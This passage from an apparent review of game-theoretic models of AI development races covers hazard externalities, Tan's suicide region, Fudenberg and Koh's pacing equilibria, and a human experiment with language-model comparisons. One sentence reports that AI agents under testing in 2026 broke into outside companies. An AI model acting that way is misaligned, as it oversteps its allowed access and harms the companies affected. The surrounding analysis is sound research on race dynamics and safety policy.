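If a common rule makes all three labs wait, none of them loses ground. The only cost is that their earnings arrive later, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month, so the labs as a group would accept a month's delay if it lowered the hazard by more than that. A lab that waits alone bears the same cost but removes only a third as much hazard, because the other two labs continue. It would therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would lower the hazard by more than 0.75%. This difference is the hazard externality.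 Each lab's caution protects all three equally, so two thirds of the benefit goes to its rivals.

The lab also becomes less likely to win the prize, which adds another 7.5%. A racing lab therefore slows down only if a month is worth at least 8.3%, which is 33 times the figure for a common rule. The next table shows the results with one or both of these pressures removed.

| Pressures on the labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
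|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Takeoff here means the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. I calculated the 37-month figure from Gan's formula for the arrival date, and the other figures come from the paper.

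The contest's share of the danger depends on which pressure is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which covers 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards covers only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the pressures multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

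If racing at full speed carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when it goes first and 20% when it goes second, averaging 44%. The hazard externality is then the larger cause on average. Which cause matters more therefore depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is, and a policy aimed at the prize would achieve less if the probability is 25%.

### How much the calibration can support

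Two of the most important numbers, 18 months and 75%, are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes labs put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the sensitivity of the contest so that this split is an equilibrium. So the model doesn't predict that labs would finish in 18 months.

As a result, the calibration attributes to the contest all the haste that impatience and the hazard externality leave unexplained. This would include any haste that really came from employees wanting their shares to grow, or from each lab thinking its rivals were more dangerous. The 91% is a reasonable estimate of how strong the contest would have to be if nothing else were pushing the labs, but it doesn't measure how strong the contest is.

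The fit fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in less time, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk and waiting becomes less attractive. With a nine-month takeoff, 50% is not an equilibrium at any sensitivity, because a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better by either slowing almost to a stop or racing as fast as it could. This is a serious limitation, since the median forecasts of takeoff length that Gan cites range from 9 to 18 months.

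The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, but the surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. Competition can still matter when the fit fails. In the nine-month case, for example, if the contest keeps its original sensitivity, the labs race at the maximum possible speed and finish in seven months.

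Some of the directional predictions are more robust than the shares. The predicted probability of catastrophe rises with the number of labs, from 53% for two to 75% for three and 81% for four. These figures assume that a new lab adds danger only by making the others hurry, and that it adds no hazard if the pace of all labs is held fixed. If each lab's frontier instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, labs can respond to a new rival by slowing down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

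One lab's restraint also achieves little when any lab can cause the disaster. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule. Most of the fall comes from that lab's own slowing, which would lower the probability to about 61% even if the other two raced exactly as before. The rest comes from the other two also slowing somewhat.

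The most surprising prediction is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them closer to both the danger and the prize, so no lab would have a private reason to hurry. In the baseline model, by contrast, leaks that bring labs closer together make a race more dangerous unless they also reduce enmity. In practice, labs publish after delays and keep some research secret, which restores part of the advantage of being first. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same findings.

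### Why a shared disaster might not deter anyone

In Gan's model, labs consider the danger but give it too little weight. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, reaches the more extreme conclusion that in a two-player race, the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when the players deploy.

Each player in the model can deploy AGI first or let the other do it. AGI is worth V to the winner and works with probability π. If it fails, both players lose D. Deploying costs I, and the loser gets no share of the prize. The payoffs are

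πV − (1 − π)D − I for deploying first,

and −(1 − π)D for letting the rival deploy.

The expected loss from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

For example, let π be 0.5, the cost 10 and the harm from a disaster, D, 100. Each player then wants to deploy first if AGI is worth more than 20, but deploying has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If AGI is worth 60, deploying first has an expected payoff of −30, which is better than the −50 from letting the rival deploy first. Raising D to 1,000 leaves the lower limit at 20 and moves the upper one to 1,020, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without deterring either player from deploying first.

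Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. A state can preserve the peace by not striking first, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In the AGI race, waiting offers no protection, because the rival deploys and exposes both players to the same danger.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a different conclusion from very similar assumptions. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of coming first drops from one half to x.

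With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, accelerating raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − 0.3) × (100 − 20) = 16, whatever its rival does, before subtracting the shared loss c. If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating also brings on that loss, so a country accelerates if c is 10 but holds back if c is 30. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is 10. When c is 30, it has two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and earn 60 each, and one in which both accelerate and earn 30 each.

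If the rival accelerates, however, both countries lose c whatever the first country does, so c cancels out of its decision, as it does in the suicide region. The two models therefore imply the same response to a rival that accelerates, but they differ on whether the rival would accelerate if a player waited. Tan similarly describes the other model as one of the decision before a race begins and his own as one of a race already under way.

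### The belief that decides the matter

Both results follow from one condition. Let q be the probability, in a player's estimation, that its rival will go ahead even if the player holds back. By going ahead, the player causes only the disasters that would not have happened anyway. In Tan's game, with no payoff for either player if nobody deploys, it deploys if

πV − I is greater than (1 − q)(1 − π)D.

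In Abraham and colleagues' game, a country accelerates if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than (1 − q)c. The shared disaster disappears from either condition only if q is exactly 1.

In the example with AGI worth 60 and a disaster of 100, a player deploys if it is more than 60% sure that its rival would. If the disaster is ten times worse, it has to be more than 96% sure. So the worse the disaster, the less doubt about its rival it takes to stop a player from deploying. The claim that the disaster's size is irrelevant holds at one extreme value of q and can be badly wrong just below it.

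This counts against applying the suicide region to a whole race, but not to its last moments. A lab that knows its rival will deploy tomorrow has little to gain from waiting, while a lab deciding how fast to train next year's model has much less reason to be sure what its rival will do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also suggests that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a high enough shared hazard rules out racing forever.

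The cancellation also depends on who can cause the disaster. In Tan's game the loser never deploys, and in the game of Abraham and colleagues a second accelerating country adds no danger to the first. Suppose instead that the shared harm is 30 if one country accelerates and 50 if both do. A country that joins a race its rival has started then adds 20 to the harm and gains only 16. Holding back is better whatever the rival does, so neither country races. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the limitations of their model. A lab can therefore use a rival's recklessness to excuse its own only if one more reckless lab adds no danger.

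A player may also choose how carefully to proceed, which Tan's players cannot do when they deploy. Suppose each lab in the baseline two-lab race loses an extra L in a disaster. Winning the race rather than losing it is still worth se, because the rival's AI was just as likely to fail and the extra loss cancels. But an accident with the lab's own AI is now worse for it, and the safety level becomes µ(1 + L)/(2e). With µ = 1.5 and full enmity, an L of one third is enough to bring the labs from 0.75 to full safety. In the extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where states differ in how much they mind a disaster, expected safety also rises, or at least doesn't fall, as the average loss from a disaster increases.

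### Labs that trust only themselves

If each player believes it is the more careful one, disaster re-enters Tan's comparison, but now encourages deployment instead of discouraging it. A player that gives its own system a 50% chance of working and its rival's a 30% chance sees an extra benefit in going first, equal to D × (0.5 − 0.3), which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium grows with D, so the more such a player fears disaster, the more reason it has to rush. With D = 100, the premium is 20, which exceeds the cost of deploying, so the player would deploy to stop its rival even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

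Both players can hold this belief, but they cannot both be right. An independent comparison of their precautions would remove the premium for at least one of them, provided the less careful player accepted the comparison. This is a reason for inspection even if inspectors find no faults.

For the symmetric case, Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A penalty for unsafe deployment doesn't cancel if only the player that deploys pays it. To delay deployment until the two players would jointly benefit, the penalty would have to be 2D, twice what each loses in a disaster. He concedes that nobody could post that much as collateral, but a smaller penalty would still help. Sharing the prize also works, but in the running example the loser would need to receive about 45% of it. This condition is far more demanding than the baseline model's, where any pledge that reduces enmity lowers the risk unless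 the risk is already zero.

Tan also predicts that warning shots (limited disasters that show how bad a larger one would be) won't slow the race unless they lead to new penalties or a shared prize, because they change only D. I think this is too strong, because a warning shot can also change q. Abraham and colleagues emphasise that countries need common knowledge of the danger and a way to verify each other's restraint, and both would lower q. An accident could slow all the labs down if it frightens every lab and each knows that the others are frightened too. If each lab instead concludes that only its rivals are careless, the same accident increases the saviour premium and speeds them up.

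## One decision instead of repeated ones

In the baseline model, every team picks a safety level once, at the same time as the others, and keeps it until the race is over. A warning shot can't slow a team down because the team never gets to decide again. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams making small cuts to safety, but only to explain where the equilibrium comes from. No team in the game sees or responds to a rival's cut, learns from an accident, or pauses for six months and then resumes.

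Letting players respond to a rival's earlier choices can change the outcome even if the danger and the prize stay the same. In the small game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with a 30% risk of losing everything, two players who race only once both play unsafe and earn 47.6 each. Suppose each race may lead to another between the same players, and both play safe until one plays unsafe, after which both always play unsafe. The first player to play unsafe earns 85.1 instead of 59 in that race, then 47.6 instead of 59 in every later one. That player comes out ahead only if the probability of another race is below about 70%.

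AI labs may not get a second race, so several models put the repeated decisions inside a single one.

### An answer that comes too late

*To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han of Teesside University and colleagues, divides the race into W rounds. In each round a developer plays safe, which has a cost and moves it forward one step, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it s steps. A developer that always plays unsafe therefore finishes in W/s rounds. Every round brings a small income, which the developers share in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a large prize. An unsafe developer risks a setback that wipes out its own gains. The probability of a setback is p if the developer played unsafe in every round and proportionally lower if it played unsafe in only some. Someone may also discover the unsafe play in any round, and the developer then earns nothing for that round.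 Strategies spread by imitation, as in the networks of Cimpeanu and colleagues.

In a short race, the final prize far outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers reach and share it s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p, so both do better by being safe if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. Safe play needs a higher p to spread, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize when competing with a safe one. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, safe play earns more only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between these thresholds, everyone would do better if all were safe, but unsafe play takes over.

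Han and colleagues also include a developer that plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Such strategies are good at protecting cooperation in repeated games, but they don't change the outcome of a short race. The copier falls behind in the rival's first unsafe round, and matching the rival's speed afterward doesn't close the gap, so the rival still takes the entire prize. Retaliation works in the repeated game above because there is always more income to lose, but in this race almost all the income arrives at the finish.

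In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and developers who always work safely or copy others take over the population. Copying does better than unconditional safety when unsafe work is hard to detect. Han and colleagues also find the opposite problem when risk is low, where developers stay safe although faster work would raise their average payoff. Han and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging risk-taking there. Their measure of welfare counts only what developers earn, so this is poor advice for dangers that fall on the public.

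The share of players who are safe at the start can matter as much as the length of the race. In the small game above, all-safe and all-unsafe populations are both stable at a 60% risk. The payoffs imply that safe play spreads only if more than about 68% of players are already safe. At an 80% risk, that threshold falls to 19%. Two industries with the same technology and dangers could therefore end up with opposite safety habits if they start with different shares of safe players.

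### Waiting until a technology is safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can wait before deploying a technology. Each state's knowledge of the technology has three levels, with a fixed chance of rising one level in each period. A state can deploy any version its knowledge allows, or none. The most advanced version it can build is the most likely to win and also the most likely to cause a disaster. A version one level lower is safer because the state understands it better. At the third level the technology is perfectly safe. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1.

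Suppose both states are at the second level. If they wait for the third, each has an even chance of winning and expects to lose e/2. Let h be the probability that deploying the weaker version ends the race, whether through victory or disaster, and let δ be the probability of disaster alone. Deploying then brings an expected gain of he/2 and an expected loss of δ, so both states wait as long as he/2 ≤ δ.

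A state that has fallen behind has less to gain from waiting. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, while deploying its best version gives it an 18% chance of victory and a 12% chance of disaster, either of which ends the race. Deploying then reduces its expected loss from a rival's victory by 0.3e and adds an expected loss of 0.12 from disaster, so it gambles if e is above 0.4. Any hope of catching up would raise that threshold. The laggard therefore deploys before it has caught up only if it is both hostile enough to dread losing and capable enough to have a real chance of winning. The leader may also take more risk, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

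When all capabilities are public in the baseline, close races are the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reverses this prediction when the laggard is capable and highly hostile. Shared risk then falls as the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If the laggard is weak or only moderately hostile, catching up raises the risk, as the baseline would suggest.

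As usual, more enmity either raises the lowest risk that any equilibrium allows or leaves it unchanged. Stafford and colleagues focus on that lowest risk throughout, so real states that fail to coordinate could face higher risk. They also find that the pattern for laggards holds with three racers and the results are largely similar if no level of knowledge is perfectly safe.

Risk compensation appears in this model too, because a safer technology can lead a state to deploy when it would otherwise have waited. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, a laggard whose best version has slightly more than a 17% chance of causing a disaster can hold back in equilibrium. If the chance is slightly below 17%, the laggard always deploys, and the overall risk jumps.

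### Deploying too early or too late

States in that model learn with time, but firms can also learn from each other's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms whose AI products may be unsafe. Each can deploy now, or test its product for one period and then decide. Deployment reveals for certain whether a product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period. Testing never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. If one firm's product is unsafe, the other's is more likely to be unsafe too, because developers use similar methods. A firm that deploys a safe product first keeps a share k of the later market, where k is more than half.

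The formulas of Choi and colleagues give examples of both kinds of mistake. In each example, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and an unsafe product costs a firm as much as a safe one would earn it in one period as a monopolist. All payoffs are measured in units of that monopoly profit.

Suppose the products have a 55% chance of being unsafe and testing catches every fault. Each firm earns 0.225 if both wait and 0.175 if both deploy immediately. If the first firm to deploy keeps 80% of the market, deploying alone earns 0.26 and leaves the rival with 0.09. Both firms therefore deploy too early, in another prisoner's dilemma. If the first firm keeps only 65%, deploying alone earns about 0.19, less than the 0.225 from waiting together. But a firm that waits while its rival deploys earns only about 0.16, less than the 0.175 it would get by deploying too. Each firm therefore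 waits if it expects the other to wait and deploys if it expects the other to deploy. Choi and colleagues call the equilibrium in which both deploy a race driven by the fear of missing out.

Now suppose the products have a 60% chance of being unsafe, tests catch 75% of unsafe products, and the first firm keeps 55% of the market. Each firm earns 0.1 if both deploy now and about 0.07 if both wait. If only one deploys, it earns 0.02, while the other earns 0.18 because it learns from its rival's deployment whether the product is safe. Both firms therefore wait, and each earns less than if both had deployed.

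"Too late" here means later than would maximize the firms' combined profits. The firms pay for only part of the harm, and Choi and colleagues find that when the total harm to society is large, welfare is usually highest if neither firm deploys in the first period. In that case, a delay that lowers the firms' profits may still be good for everyone else.

When the probability of an unsafe product is low, firms may deploy too early. As it rises, they may instead deploy too late, and at high enough risk they make neither mistake. A larger advantage for the first firm can make early deployment a problem again. These results assume that withdrawing an unsafe product ends the harm. If the first unsafe deployment is a catastrophe, the firm that waited can't benefit from learning that the product was unsafe.

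### When firms can slow down and speed up again

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, gives its two firms the most freedom. Each chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so if time is measured in years, one unit of capability is a year's work at full speed.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. The firms face a shared risk of disaster only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the risk may grow the further above it that firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

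Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βA′), with α greater than β and both greater than 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it. If both firms progress equally, each firm's profit rises at a rate of α − β per unit of capability. Firms discount future profits at a rate r greater than α − β.

The simplest case has a constant hazard λ everywhere above the threshold. Take two equally capable firms that have just reached it. If both pace, moving at speed g along the threshold forever, each firm's future profits are worth

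1/(r − g(α − β))

times its current yearly profit. If both race forever, they are worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

If α − β is 0.04, g is 0.5 and r is 0.06, pacing is worth 1/(0.06 − 0.02) = 25. Racing is worth 33.3 at a hazard of 0.01 and 20 at a hazard of 0.03. The two are worth the same at a hazard of 0.02, and above that the pair does better by pacing.

These values measure only profit. At a hazard of 0.01 a year, racing forever makes eventual disaster certain, with a 50% chance that it comes within 69 years. The firms still prefer racing because they discount the distant future and ignore what the rest of the world would lose. If they counted some of those losses, a lower hazard would be enough to make them accept pacing.

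Joint payoffs show what the two firms would prefer to do together, but what each will do when it can't control the other depends on two separate cutoffs that Fudenberg and Koh derive. They look for equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and safety threshold. Pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard, λ, is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and constant racing is an equilibrium if λ is at most (1 − g)α. If the hazard rises with distance, λ is replaced in both conditions by a single effective hazard, calculated from the value of racing.

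In the example, the lower cutoff is 0.02, which is also the point where joint racing and joint pacing have equal payoffs. The two match because a firm that races from a tie can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing. Its rival can't get ahead of it, and the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. So if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, either firm is sure to gain by breaking away.

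The upper cutoff depends on α itself, so knowing α − β is not enough to find it. For each year it paces, a leader facing a rival that always races gives up 1 − g units of capability, each worth α to it, and avoids that year's hazard. Slowing down while the rival races is therefore worthwhile only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α. The table uses α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, which puts the upper cutoff at 0.05.

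| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 33.3 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.02 | 25 | 25 | Both |
| 0.03 | 25 | 20 | Both |
| 0.06 | 25 | 12.5 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

At a hazard of 0.03, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if it expects the other to race. If α were 0.05 and β were 0.01, the joint payoffs would be the same, but the upper cutoff would be 0.025 and constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

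In a numerical example in the paper, with a rising hazard, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival has caught up. The outcome then depends heavily on what the rival does next. If the rival slows down too, the result is permanent safety. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short safe period, and its payoff is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start.

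### What pacing asks of the leader

In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. Once the firms are level, they pace together. This is different from a freeze that holds every firm in its current position.

A leader with a large advantage may refuse to give it up. At a hazard of 0.03, with α = 0.10, a leader at the safety threshold will wait only if its lead is less than about 4.5 years of full-speed work. The rival gains half a year on it each year, so closing a lead of that size takes nine years. With a larger lead, the leader races forever, because it earns more for as long as the lead lasts. In the baseline model, a large lead instead allows a team to choose full safety, because the team needs its lead only once, to win. Above the upper cutoff, even a leader with a very large advantage paces once it is at the threshold.

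Firms can also be too far past the threshold to prefer pausing. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing capabilities remain hazardous until safety catches up. In the running example, two firms that are level with each other will pause only if they are less than about 2.5 years of full-speed work above the threshold, which means waiting up to five years. At a hazard of 0.06, they would wait up to about 11.5 years. Firms may therefore accept a call to pause early on but reject one later, even though the hazard is the same.

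Faster safety progress favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, pacing is worth 33.3 instead of 25, and the upper cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.025. A hazard of 0.03 then rules out constant racing. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard increases with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. But if the hazard rises linearly from zero at the threshold, both cutoffs stay above zero however close g comes to the maximum speed, so better safety research alone would not eliminate the racing equilibrium.

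### Progress that rivals cannot see

Firms usually develop a model internally before anyone outside knows what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a capability becomes visible to rivals, profitable and dangerous only after a delay of L. If one firm secretly races while its rival paces, it builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can never close the gap because both firms have the same maximum speed. A longer delay makes cheating more tempting because it allows a larger lead.

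With α = 0.10 and a hazard of 0.03, pacing survives delays of up to about nine years. The limit falls to about four years at a hazard of 0.025 and only ten months at 0.021. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper one. The limits are also shorter when the whole process runs faster. If the profit growth rate, hazard and discount rate were all ten times as high, the nine-year limit would shrink to eleven months.

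*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. This holds within the model, but it assumes that internal systems are harmless until deployment. The agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 were still being tested at the time. If internal models carry the hazard of 0.03 from the start and profits still arrive only at deployment, secret racing in the running example is worth less than 21 at every delay, compared with 25 for pacing, so secrecy no longer makes cheating profitable. A lab tempted to race in secret must therefore believe that its unreleased models are safe, and an evaluator who shows that they aren't could help sustain pacing without telling rivals anything.

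In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at full speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both have stopped. Suppose a year of a firm's own development raises its profit by 10%, a year of its rival's lowers it by 6%, and the hazard (the yearly rate of disaster) starts at 0 and rises by 0.02 each year. It would be best for the firms jointly to stop after two years, when the hazard reaches their joint gain of 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. In equilibrium, the frontier advances for five years, until the hazard reaches the 0.10 that a firm gains from its own progress. The probability of disaster is then about 22%, compared with 4% if they had stopped after two years.

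Racing for five years is still better than racing forever. At that point, a firm that stops knows its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue alone. If the rival would learn of the stop too slowly, this argument fails, and there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops. If detection is fast but imperfect, the firms do stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

However, a modest improvement in monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach, while a large one would help. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and this can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. A further increase in detection speed restores it.

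### How much these models can predict

The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose instead that one believes it is 0.01 and the other 0.03. The first expects 33.3 from racing, whatever its rival does, so it won't pace. The outcome therefore depends on the belief of the least worried firm. If there were three firms and only one raced, the other two would still face the full hazard, because the hazard depends only on the most capable firm.

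The model also takes safety progress, g, as given. A real pause could raise g if labs moved researchers and chips to safety work, or lower it if safety researchers needed to study stronger models. If g fell to 0.25, pacing would be worth only 20, the same as racing at a hazard of 0.03. Whether a pause can sustain itself may therefore depend on what labs do during it, which the firms in the model don't choose.

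A more general objection is that repeated games allow so many outcomes that a model built on them is hard to prove wrong. If the probability of another race in the repeated prisoner's dilemma above is 90%, the players can both stay safe or both stay unsafe. They can also agree that one of them may play unsafe in every tenth race while the other stays safe, since both still earn more than if cooperation collapsed. The general result, called the folk theorem, is that if players are patient enough, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium.

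The objection applies to Fudenberg and Koh's model once firms can react to the whole history of the race. With α = 0.10 and a hazard of 0.03, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safety threshold, and both gain more than they would from pacing. This is successful cooperation from the firms' point of view, but it exposes everyone to disaster. Regulators who see labs coordinating therefore can't assume that they are coordinating on safety.

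When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, no threats based on past moves, however elaborate, can sustain permanent pacing as an equilibrium unless it is worth at least as much as racing. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that if risk is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, constant racing is the only outcome from a tie at the threshold. In the running example, this requires r + λ to exceed 0.34, but it is 0.07 at a hazard of 0.01. Their upper limit on the probability of disaster requires r to be greater than α and g to be greater than 0.5, and the example meets neither condition.

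These models therefore make weaker directional predictions than the baseline does. In the baseline, lower enmity reduces the risk unless the risk is already zero. In these models, faster safety progress or a higher hazard makes pacing possible under more conditions, but firms may keep racing wherever racing and pacing are both equilibria. Their choice then depends on what each firm expects the others to do, so the risk can change a great deal even if the technology, the profits and the number of firms stay the same.

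## Evidence from experiments, simulation games and scientific races

No experiment has randomly assigned extra rivals to real AI labs to see whether they become more careless. Tests of race models therefore have to come from settings that resemble AI development only in some respects, and each setting has its own problems of external validity.

### Volunteers in a two-player race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned Han's model of a multi-round race into an experiment, which they report in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited volunteers online, matched them in pairs and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's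 choice, progress and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

As in Han's model, playing Unsafe more often raised the risk of a setback that wiped out a player's earnings, but here only a winner could suffer one. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

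Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main expectations in advance. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither expectation. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. The true difference could still be up to about six percentage points in either direction, so the result rules out only a large effect.

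The theory had predicted a large effect. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the experiment's accompanying evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy whoever earns more. With its standard settings, the model predicts Unsafe choices 98.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 1.9% of the time at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han can bring the model close to the data, but only by adding a lot of noise. In the best-fitting version, a player who meets someone earning 50 points more copies them only 62% of the time, and players switch to a random strategy 5% of the time. With that much noise, the model would predict a mixture of Safe and Unsafe play under a wide range of payoffs.

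A third group, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, more than either of the other groups, with p-values just under 0.05. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum risk. In the regressions, which control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, neither higher-risk group differs significantly from the 10% group.

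### Matching a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the same data. They had not registered these patterns in advance, so the findings are exploratory and might not hold in a new sample.

The clearest pattern is that players matched their opponents' moves. The table shows effects on the log-odds of an Unsafe choice. A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time chooses it about 65% of the time after an opponent's Unsafe move.

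| Version of the analysis | Opponent just played Unsafe | Each step ahead of the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects only | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | +0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| Effects can depend on each other | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| The same, plus the first-round choice | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered type of regression | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

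The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is much less robust. It is statistically significant in only one of these four versions, and only barely. In the simplest version it has the opposite sign, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The signs differ because the negative coefficients apply only when both players have just chosen Safe. When a player has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients behind the third row add up to +0.17 for each step ahead, so falling behind makes that player less likely to choose Unsafe again.

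In the last row, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, even the matching effect narrowly misses significance. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that none of these coefficients measures a causal effect, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race. An experimenter could test the position effect directly by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

I think the matching result should still be taken seriously, because people often copy an opponent's last move in other repeated games too. If labs do the same, a model in which each side responds to the other is more realistic than the baseline, where teams choose once. However, the players saw every choice their opponent made, and labs can only match the choices they can see.

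### What the rules of the game settle in advance

The experiment can't test whether safety slows developers down, because the slowdown is built into its rules. Choosing Safe also earns fewer points. In each round, two players who both choose Safe earn 1 point each, and two who both choose Unsafe earn 2 each. If only one chooses Unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. Leaving aside the risk of a setback, both players do better when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe.

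The number of competitors was also fixed. Nobody played without a rival, so the results cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher payoff. Every player was an individual, the company with the most steps always won, and all the instructions described the task as a race.

The danger in the game also differs from the one that worries people about AI, because a setback harms only the winner and the loser keeps its earnings from every round. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the opponent always plays Unsafe. A player who also always plays Unsafe ties and has a 10% chance of keeping 68 points, an average of 6.8. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points for certain. A lab that lost a real race, however, would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by its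 rival. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about enmity or the hazard externality, and little about how a lab would treat a danger it shares with everyone.

### Language models in the same race

Simulations with language models are much cheaper than experiments with people, and a researcher could instruct each model to act as the head of a lab. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself, and compared the first five rounds with the human data. They also measured how much each of five facts, such as the opponent's last move, helped predict the next choice.

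| Players | Unsafe choices | Most useful fact for predicting the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | opponent's last move (48% of predictive weight) |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | gap in progress (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | opponent's last move (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | maximum risk, which is enough on its own |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | gap in progress (33%) |
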